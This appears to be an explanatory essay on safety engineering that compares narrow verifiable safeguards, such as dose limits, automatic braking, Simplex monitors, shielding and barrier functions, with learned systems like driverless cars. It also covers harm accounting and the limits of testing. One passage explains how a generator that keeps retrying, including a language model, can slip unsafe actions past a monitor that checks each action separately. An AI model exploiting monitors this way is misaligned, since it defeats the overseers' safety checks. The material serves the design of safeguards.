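# Narrow verifiable safeguards and general learned competence as sources of safety

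## What is being compared, and how is a safety benefit counted?

Engineers protect people from dangerous machines, and from their own mistakes, in two main ways. They can add a narrow safeguard, a component that prevents one defined kind of harm and does nothing else, such as a limit on the dose a hospital pump can deliver. Or they can rely on general learned competence, which is skill across a whole task, or many tasks, that a system acquires by training on data and that nobody writes down as rules. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice between putting simple, checkable limits around an AI system and trying to train it to act well in everything it does, and most would do some of both. Driving, medicine and computer security already provide evidence on what each approach prevents.

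Driving has a clear example of each. Automatic emergency braking is a feature of ordinary cars. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the system applies the brakes when sensors detect that the car is close to hitting a vehicle or pedestrian in front. The human driver does everything else, including steering, choosing a speed, reading signs and deciding whether to set off. If another car runs a red light and comes in from the side, the system will usually do nothing.

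Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company's robotaxis handle all of the driving. The cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), supplemented by a detailed stored map. Developers in the field once wrote a separate module for each task, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing a green light. Waymo found this approach unmaintainable at scale and moved to a few large trained models. Together they form a learned policy, a trained model that chooses actions from what it observes. A separate validation layer then checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based, but it resembles a narrow safeguard, so the car's safety record may not be due to the large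 models alone.

### Two distinctions

Small checkable devices and large learned systems differ both in how much they do and in how anyone can know what they will do. These are separate properties, so a system can be verifiable whether it is narrow or general. A system is verifiable if someone can show, by proof or exhaustive check, that it meets a written requirement (its specification) under stated assumptions. Most learned systems are not verifiable at present, though the definition doesn't exclude them. Engineers can prove some properties of small trained networks, but nobody can prove that a large driving model will never hit a pedestrian.

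The dose limit is narrow because the pump only compares the number a nurse enters with a stored maximum, and it is verifiable because an engineer can try every number the keypad allows. One assumption, which this check does not establish, is that the stored maximum is right for the patient.

Automatic braking is just as narrow, but often only partly checkable. The rule for when to brake can be simple arithmetic on distance and closing speed, but a component that may be a trained camera system must first identify the shape ahead as a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a machine-learning component of this kind in a pedestrian braking system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers need one here because they cannot test every possible image of a pedestrian. A device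 with a narrow job may also do it badly. In November 2026, NHTSA reported in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models in preliminary tests had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

A driverless car uses a learned system that is broad within one domain. It must respond to a police officer's hand signals at a crash scene, but it has no use outside driving. A large language model is learned and general. The same trained model can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question.

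People confuse the two distinctions because they are correlated. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rule-based guardrails for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software), explains the correlation. If an agent has a defined job and a short list of tools, its developers can list in advance what it must never do. A full list is far harder to write for an agent with open-ended tasks and broad access. Every benchmark the study found with checkable, general rules of this sort concerned agents for a single domain, but 20 of the 25 single-domain benchmarks had no such rules.

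### The accounting formula

Four numbers determine how much harm a measure prevents, whichever kind of measure it is:

harm prevented = total harm × target share × coverage × effectiveness

Target share is the share of all harm that the measure can affect. Coverage is the share of vehicles, patients or computers that use the measure. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the measure cuts the kind of harm it targets. Public health researchers use the same arithmetic. The Lives Saved Tool, a model that health ministries use to plan programmes for mothers and children, combines the change in an intervention's coverage, its effectiveness against a given cause of death, and the percentage of deaths from that cause that the intervention can affect.

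Target share depends on which harm one counts. Rear-end crashes made up 32.5% of all US crashes in 2019 but only 7.1% of fatal ones, according to the federal braking rule quoted in ITS Digest's *NHTSA Mandates Automatic Emergency Braking*. A device that stopped every rear-end crash would therefore reduce total crashes by a much larger share than fatal crashes. Pedestrian detection widens the target considerably, because pedestrians account for more than 7,000 of the nearly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

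Coverage lags behind sales by decades. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) estimated that 28% of registered US vehicles had front automatic braking in 2023, about 17 years after the feature first appeared. The institute expected 51% by 2028 and 95% only by 2045. Almost all new light vehicles now come with it, but the average car on US roads is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council.

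The effectiveness and coverage figures must describe the same device, and "automatic braking" covers systems of very different strength. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, the insurers' research institute that helped broker the pledge, reports that twenty carmakers have now met a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A system qualifies if it takes 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both. The coming federal standard requires systems that can prevent a crash with another vehicle at up to 62 mph. Multiplying the coverage of the weaker systems by the effectiveness of the stronger ones would overstate the benefit. Effectiveness should also be net of any harm the measure causes. For example, NHTSA is asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of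 unexpected braking.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a region has 1,000 road injuries a year. Safeguard A is a simple device, fitted to most cars, that halves one common kind of injury. System B is a learned driver that prevents most injuries of every kind but drives only one car in a thousand.

| | Target share | Coverage | Effectiveness | Injuries prevented per year | Same, at full coverage |
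|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 30% | 80% | 50% | 120 | 150 |
| System B | 100% | 0.1% | 80% | 0.8 | 800 |

For A, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 120. For B, it is 1,000 × 1.00 × 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.8. A has therefore prevented 150 times as much harm as B, but B would prevent more than five times as much as A if each were in every car. The safeguard that has prevented more harm can thus differ from the one that could prevent more, even when everyone agrees on the data. B would match A's current total at 15% of cars, and at 19% it would exceed the most A could prevent.

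The gap in coverage between real systems is even wider than in the example. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than a hundredth of one percent of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, but over so few miles, the national total of crashes prevented is still small.

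Realized benefit is the harm a measure has prevented so far. Potential benefit is the harm that wider use could prevent, which always has to be forecast. NHTSA projects that its braking standard will save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, which is a potential benefit. The agency first gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply and now proposes September 2031. The 800 injuries in the last column of the table are also a potential benefit. That figure is right only if B would be as effective everywhere as it was in its first few cars, which probably drove on roads its makers chose.

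Benefits also overlap, so one cannot simply add them. Friberg and Walker, in a paper on how to use the Lives Saved Tool, give the example of 10,000 deaths from diarrhoea and a vaccine that is 50% effective and reaches half the children. The vaccine prevents 2,500 of those deaths, leaving 7,500. A second intervention with the same effectiveness and coverage can only act on the remaining deaths, so it prevents 1,875 more rather than another 2,500.

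The same thing would happen to A and B. If B is equally good against every kind of injury, the two at full coverage would together prevent 830 injuries, not 950. It is less clear how to divide the credit, because A gets 150 of the 830 if it is counted first but only 30 if B is counted first. The Lives Saved Tool follows a convention of crediting prevention before treatment. There is no obvious convention to borrow for a car with both a learned driver and a simple emergency brake, and anyone who credits just one of them with preventing the crashes has probably chosen an order without noticing.

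### What would have happened anyway

Nobody can count prevented injuries directly, because they never happened. One has to estimate how many injuries would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual) and subtract the number that did. The usual shortcut is to compare the figures before and after the measure was introduced, but this can overstate or understate the benefit.

In an article on the benefits of safety technology, Axios reported that US traffic deaths fell 6.7% in 2025, to an estimated 36,640. The technology may have helped, but so may changes in enforcement, in drinking or in where people drove, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by concluding that technologies such as airbags, stability control and automatic braking can reduce deaths little further, because the US death rate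 has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014 despite their use.

The formula shows why that does not follow, at least for automatic braking. The feature was on 28% of vehicles in 2023 and rear-end crashes were 7.1% of fatal ones, so even a perfect system could have cut fatal crashes by only about 2% by preventing rear-end crashes. Pedestrian detection, on about 21% of vehicles, might have added nearly four points. Even together, these reductions are smaller than the change in deaths in 2025 alone. We should therefore expect a roughly flat line whether a safeguard on a minority of cars works well or does nothing.

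A safety benefit can be very large even when total deaths stay flat. The National Safety Council cites a projection that driver-assistance features could help avoid about 249,400 US deaths between 2021 and 2050 (range 152,100 to 298,300). Annual deaths stay roughly level in the same projection, so a before-and-after comparison would show almost no benefit.

*Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) describes a "rising tide" in which hospitals without a safety programme improve too, because hospitals often test such programmes just when concern about the problem has become widespread. One example is a randomized trial of emergency teams for patients who suddenly get worse. An earlier study had found 26 cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive-care admissions and unexpected deaths per 1,000 admissions, but the rate was already about 7 before the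 trial's teams started. It then fell by a further 0.39 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and by 1.41 in hospitals without them, a difference that chance could explain. Comparing only the hospitals with teams to the earlier study would have suggested a large benefit.

*How to study improvement interventions* recommends measuring a treated group and a comparison group before and after the intervention, then asking how much more the treated group changed. It adds that suitable comparison sites are often hard to find. A null result needs careful interpretation, because the comparison hospitals may have improved by adopting similar measures on their own. Chen and colleagues warn against applying such a result to a health system where hospitals are not already improving in this way.

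Driverless cars have no earlier crash record from before they were automated, so researchers use human drivers to estimate what would have happened without them. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where its cars operate and weights them by where in each county the cars go. The company describes its question as one about the effect on the status quo, which is reasonable, but the cars could also be compared with sober, attentive drivers or with human taxi drivers. Waymo says the mileage data for those comparisons are not publicly available. The choice of baseline matters especially here because many human drivers already have automatic braking, so a benchmark that includes them reflects some of the narrow safeguard's benefit.

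### Has anyone compared the two directly?

One study of driving comes fairly close to this comparison. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compares liability insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims for all human-driven cars and for the newest ones, which tend to have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, per mile, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest cars. These rates don't show which technology has prevented more harm in total, and the Waymo system includes the validation layer.

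The closest thing to a cross-industry comparison is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues. They pooled 100 studies, about a third of them of high quality, and found that engineering controls such as machine guards reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly where workers did not have to decide to use them. Safety training did little without other efforts. This appears to favor narrow safeguards over teaching people, who forget and hurry, but it is very little evidence about trained machines, and the literature search ended in 2015. The review is more useful on coverage. Laws and their enforcement had modest effects, but Dyreborg and colleagues think the total benefit could be large because these measures reach so many workers.

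No study seems to have compared narrow safeguards with general learned competence across driving, medicine and computer security, so the evidence has to come from separate studies, each with its own outcome and counterfactual. A broken leg, a drug overdose and a stolen password have no common unit, so a total for each approach would mean little. It makes more sense to compare the two approaches within each field, then see whether the same term in the formula repeatedly limits each of them.

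## How can a simple component keep a complex one safe?

Narrow safeguards and learned systems often run in the same machine. In a Waymo car, for example, a validation layer checks the paths that the large models propose. Control engineers had a standard way of combining the two, called the Simplex architecture, before today's driverless cars existed. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design lets a machine use a controller that nobody can verify and still be guaranteed safe.

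Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with programs that sort lists. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program always works, and they also have a fast one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time, a short check confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha points out that a person could even take the fast program's place.

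Physical machines are harder to keep safe, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, and nobody can take back a bad one. Sha's solution is to check whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which a simple controller could recover, which is easier than checking whether the command is correct. If recovery might not be possible, the system refuses the command. Otherwise it allows the command, even if its correctness is uncertain.

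### The four parts of Simplex

- The high-performance controller does the task. It can be a learned policy, and nobody has to trust it.
- The fallback controller is simple and trusted. Engineers have shown that it can keep the machine safe from a known set of starting states, the recoverable region.
- The runtime monitor tracks the machine's state and works out whether the next command could take it outside that region.
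- The switching rule determines when the fallback controller takes over and when it hands control back.

In each control cycle, often a fraction of a second, the high-performance controller proposes a command. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in when the monitor could next intervene. If that state is in the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. The switching rule usually requires some margin before it returns control to the high-performance controller, because rapid alternation between the two can itself make a machine unstable.

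The safety argument is that the machine starts in the recoverable region and, at each later moment, either the next command keeps it there or the fallback controller takes over while recovery is still possible. This argument does not depend on how the high-performance controller picks its commands, so it holds whether that controller is excellent, broken or hostile. It would fail if the fallback controller did not work as proved, if the monitor was wrong about the region or if the switch came too late.

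The simple parts also need protection from the complex one. Sha requires that they always run on time and that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this by running a neural network and a safe controller on one chip, in two compartments that a small supervising program keeps apart. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, falling back to the safe controller prevented failures that the network would have caused.

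Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle. Sha counts the 747 laws as simple because engineers had used them for more than 25 years and understood them well, so some of the trust in this fallback comes from experience.

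### A braking example

Suppose a learned policy is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller can only brake in a straight line. Braking takes 0.2 seconds to begin and then slows the car at 7 m/s².

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

= 20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 4 + 28.6 = 32.6 m

The monitor must therefore start braking before the gap falls to 32.6 m. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks, so it should brake whenever it measures a gap under 34.6 m. The car would then stop in time even if the policy failed to detect the obstacle.

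On a slippery road the same brakes might slow the car at only 3.5 m/s². The car then needs 4 + 57.1 = 61.1 m to stop. If the monitor waits until 32.6 m to brake, the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or roughly 50 km/h. No component has malfunctioned, but the proof assumed that the car could brake at 7 m/s², which it can't do on this road. Engineers could set the threshold at 61.1 m in all weather, but the car would then brake on dry roads for obstacles that the policy had plenty of room to avoid.

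### Following a moving car

A car in traffic needs a less crude rule, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe gap is:

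d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B)

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. The response time, ρ, is the longest the rear car might take to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B, which is larger than b. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. The max(0, …) keeps the result from going negative when the front car is much faster.

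In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the safe gap is 6.0 + 0.1 + 53.0 − 25.0 = 34.1 m. If the front car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate, the formula again gives 32.6 m with the delay and braking rate from the earlier example.

The proof assumes the worst behaviour that these limits allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes only at b. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so the cars do not collide if it is positive at both moments. Hasuo noted that researchers had done such proofs by hand and could have made mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to produce a machine-checked proof for movement along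 the lane.

Hasuo also shows how RSS fits into Simplex. The monitor checks the formula, and the fallback is braking at b, so nobody has to prove anything about the learned driver. But each rule covers only one kind of scene, such as following or crossing, and there are a huge number of scenes. Where no rule applies, the learned driver has no safeguard.

B is hard to choose because it describes someone else's car. If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies. Engineers could avoid this problem by assuming that any car ahead might stop instantly, but at 20 m/s this raises the gap in the example from 34.1 m to 59.1 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to choose reasonable values.

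### Correcting an action instead of taking over

Simplex temporarily takes control away from the high-performance controller, but shielding and control barrier functions can leave it in control and change only its unsafe commands.

Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) starts from a rule, such as "never enter the pit", written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. An algorithm then builds the shield from this rule and a simplified model of the environment.

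In effect, the algorithm works backwards from the states that break the rule. It marks those states, then marks every state in which all available actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. If a robot near a pit proposes to go forward, the shield might substitute "turn right", the kind of override that *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates. Working backwards matters because a robot sliding towards a pit may lose the ability to avoid it several steps before falling in.

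In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding also helped the system learn. The main drawback of shielding is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. If the model leaves out a pit, the shield will not protect the robot from it.

Control barrier functions suit machines whose state varies smoothly, such as cars and drones. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The safe set contains all states where h(x) ≥ 0. It is an invariant set if the machine, once inside, never leaves. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state there is some command that satisfies

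dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more and more slowly as it nears zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the main theorem, that commands which obey the inequality keep the machine in the safe set. In each cycle, a filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes this as the minimum perturbation.

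For example, suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 2 m from a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 2 m, and let α(h) be 0.5h. When the robot heads straight for the wall, h falls at exactly the robot's speed, so the inequality limits the speed to half of h. At 12 m from the wall the limit is 5 m/s, and a proposed speed of 3 m/s passes unchanged. At 6 m the limit is 2 m/s, so the filter reduces the proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s. At 2 m the robot has to stop. A car can't change speed instantly, so its h would have to include its stopping distance.

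This is gentler than an emergency stop, but it has its own problems. Corrections can switch rapidly on and off near the edge of the safe set and wear out the machinery, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Two constraints may also conflict, leaving no command that satisfies both. For many machines with limited brakes and motors, finding a valid h is still an open problem.

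### What the monitor has to see

All of these examples assume that the monitor has the correct position of the obstacle. In a real car, as with automatic braking, that information usually comes from learned perception, and Hasuo calls neural networks a big source of perception error. If the monitor relies on the same network as the driving system and that network misses a stopped lorry, the monitor's calculations will be correct but based on the wrong distance.

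Sha and others responded with Perception Simplex, which gives the monitor its own, simpler sensing. A geometric algorithm groups lidar returns into objects without trying to recognize them. The paper works out how tall an obstacle must be, at each distance, to guarantee that the algorithm detects it, and from this derives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle that is not in the way.

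In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use some learned outputs, which safety standards normally forbid. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if the learned output is independent of the function that the safety layer guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, but a learned preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector is not, because a single fault there could affect both the detector and its backup. They also exclude outputs that come after the obstacle detector, and leave the analysis of those outputs for later work.

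The car is guaranteed not to hit an obstacle when learned obstacle detection fails, provided that lane detection, the sensors and the brakes all work, the obstacle is stationary or moving away, and the car's speed is below the limit. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection adds no new kind of failure, since a car that can't find its lane is dangerous anyway. That is reasonable, but independence here only concerns which components use which outputs. Both detectors use the same sensors, so an unusual scene might make both fail at once.

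For such double faults, Bansal and colleagues prove only that the new design is at least as risky as Perception Simplex and at most as risky as the learned system alone. If every fault had a 50% chance of passing along each link, their formulas would give a 50% chance of system failure with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the new design and 75% with no safety layer. The new design therefore gives up some protection in a case that may not be rare.

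### The price of caution

In return, the car reaches its destination more often. Bansal and colleagues simulated a learned driver that fails to detect an obstacle. They ran each combination of design and position ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
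| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The simulated roads had no other traffic, and the weather was clear. The researchers caused every missed detection on purpose, so the results show how each design handles a missed obstacle but not how often detection would fail. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety designs stopped the car, and it never completed the route. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported the obstacle to a route planner, which could then try again, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

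Few people would buy a car that abandons nine trips in ten. An overly cautious safeguard can therefore prevent less harm in total, because fewer people use it.

Engineers can make a monitor less cautious by calculating the recoverable region more accurately. The exact region is often too hard to compute, so they use a smaller one that they can prove safe, and the monitor switches to a fallback controller earlier than it needs to. Jäger and colleagues did most of the computation before the robot started moving. They calculated separate regions for different conditions, and the monitor selected the relevant region as the robot followed a path. It could also choose among several fallback controllers. The robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

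### When no safe action is left

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway with other cars on every side. If those cars close in, it cannot avoid a crash, and it can only be sure of never being in that position by staying in the parking lot. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is a weaker goal than ensuring that it is never in one. Such a rule largely doesn't cover crashes that other drivers cause, although RSS does require a car to avoid a crash when it can do so without causing another.

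Stopping can also be dangerous. Another vehicle may hit a car that halts in a fast lane, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, which is why the 777's fallback is a complete flight controller. The more situations a fallback has to handle, the more it resembles the system it backs up and the harder it is to verify. For AI agents built on language models, it is often unclear what a safe fallback would be.

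### Replacing the learned part without redoing the proof

Simplex appeals to AI developers partly because they could retrain or replace the learned controller and keep the old safety argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the old safety argument still holds after such a change. The "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, such as a learned policy or a language model.

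The common practice of having a monitor test each proposed action separately fails when the generator can keep retrying. Suppose the monitor wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions, its errors are independent, and the generator proposes only unsafe actions, trying a new one after each refusal. The chance that an unsafe action gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten tries, and about 92% after fifty. The generator need not be hostile, because many planners routinely retry.

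Wan and colleagues instead have the monitor certify a whole set of permitted actions, without relying on the generator's output. They prove that, with the worst possible generator, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal then equals the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. To limit the risk of an actual accident, the generator must also have no other route to the controls, and engineers must have certified a fallback for when the proposed action is not in the set. The limit on risk holds even if someone swaps in a hostile generator partway through. A poor generator only makes the machine fall back more often. Wan and colleagues also show that Simplex, barrier functions and shielding are special cases of their approach.

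They also prove a limit on what any monitor can do with poor information, which the braking example can illustrate. Suppose the car is 62 m from the obstacle, its sensors can't distinguish a dry road from an icy one, and the next check is 2 m further on. Driving on is safe if the road is dry. If it is icy, the car will pass the 61.1 m point and be unable to stop in time. A monitor that permits driving on in at most 5% of icy cases must also refuse it in at least 95% of dry ones. In general,

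α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous situation, β is the chance of refusing the safe action in the harmless one, and δ measures how well the observations separate the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A cleverer algorithm can't get around this. Engineers can fit better sensors, treat every road as icy or keep the car away from places where ice forms.

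### A monitor in service on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force uses a monitor and fallback that avoid most of these difficulties. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the jet upright and pulls up. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious. Defence Blog reports that the system runs in the background and that the pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre in an F-16 and survived because the system took over.

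*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the system's developer, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An unconscious pilot in a diving jet would almost certainly have died without it, but some of the other pilots might have recovered by themselves.

The system targets crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. These account for 75% of F-16 deaths and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 26% of aircraft losses. AFRL, the system's developer, says it can prevent 98% of these deaths. If that estimate is right, fitting the system to every F-16 could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. Coverage has grown since the Air Force first fitted it to some F-16 models in 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

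Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor in a driverless car. The ground doesn't move and is on the map, so the system doesn't need learned perception to find it. The sky above is nearly always empty, so pulling up is nearly always safe. A car in city traffic has to detect people and vehicles that aren't on any map, and braking isn't always enough to avoid them.

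## How much evidence does each kind of safety claim need?

Engineers can check a dose limit exhaustively, but they can't do this for a driverless car because roads present more scenes than anyone can list. Nobody can work out from the numbers inside a trained network how it will handle a new scene, either. Developers therefore have to show that a learned system is safe mostly by running it and counting its failures. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, contrasts driverless cars with curtain airbags. Airbag makers can define the conditions in which the bag must work and recreate them in a laboratory, but the conditions a driverless car meets are too varied for that.

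### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record doesn't show that p is zero, but it does count against any p that would have made such a record very unlikely. With the usual 5% cut-off, the largest p still in play satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

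For road deaths, each mile is a trial. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the US had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. A driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a death to show that it does no worse than the 2025 rate. At the 2024 rate, 252 million would have been enough. The requirement grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles.

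Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the 273 million this test requires without a death, but a fleet much safer than human drivers can still fail it. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet five times as safe would average 0.6, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one death. After one death, the same statistical standard requires about 431 million miles in total.

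Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate or show that the rate is lower than human drivers' by a given margin. They used the 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
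| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is much larger because a precise estimate requires many failures. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 failures, and at human drivers' fatality rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

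A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover that distance in 14 years. Americans drive about 8.8 billion miles every day, so a widely used system would collect the evidence quickly.

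It would have to be in wide use first, though, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths, and recommended simulation, pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. A bigger fleet also only partly solves another problem, which is that the miles are evidence about the software that drove them, and developers keep changing it. Strictly, the count starts again with each new version, although few people would ignore the old miles after a small change.

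### Where testing runs out

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets than a car does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight can be no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹). One copy of a system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

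Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, fitted a trend to the falling failure rate of a program from which testers had removed six bugs in an experiment. On that trend, the program would meet the target once 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running to show up.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached the same limit by a different argument in 1993. Suppose you know nothing beforehand about a program's failure rate and watch it run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of modelling that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in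 a billion, you would have to watch it run for about a billion hours without failing.

These limits depend on how many decisions a system makes, so they are much less severe for one that rarely has to act. If a component gets one input a month, and engineers can test it on a simulated input every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives a testing time of 16 days instead of a million years. They point out that flight control is different because it handles ten or more inputs a second. Driving also involves frequent inputs, so testing can't be shortened this way there either.

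### What a proof changes

A proof covers every input. Once an engineer has proved that the pump's software correctly compares each dose with the stored maximum, treating another thousand patients would add no evidence for that claim. But the engineer may have made a mistake in the proof, the pump may be running different software, or the stored maximum may be wrong.

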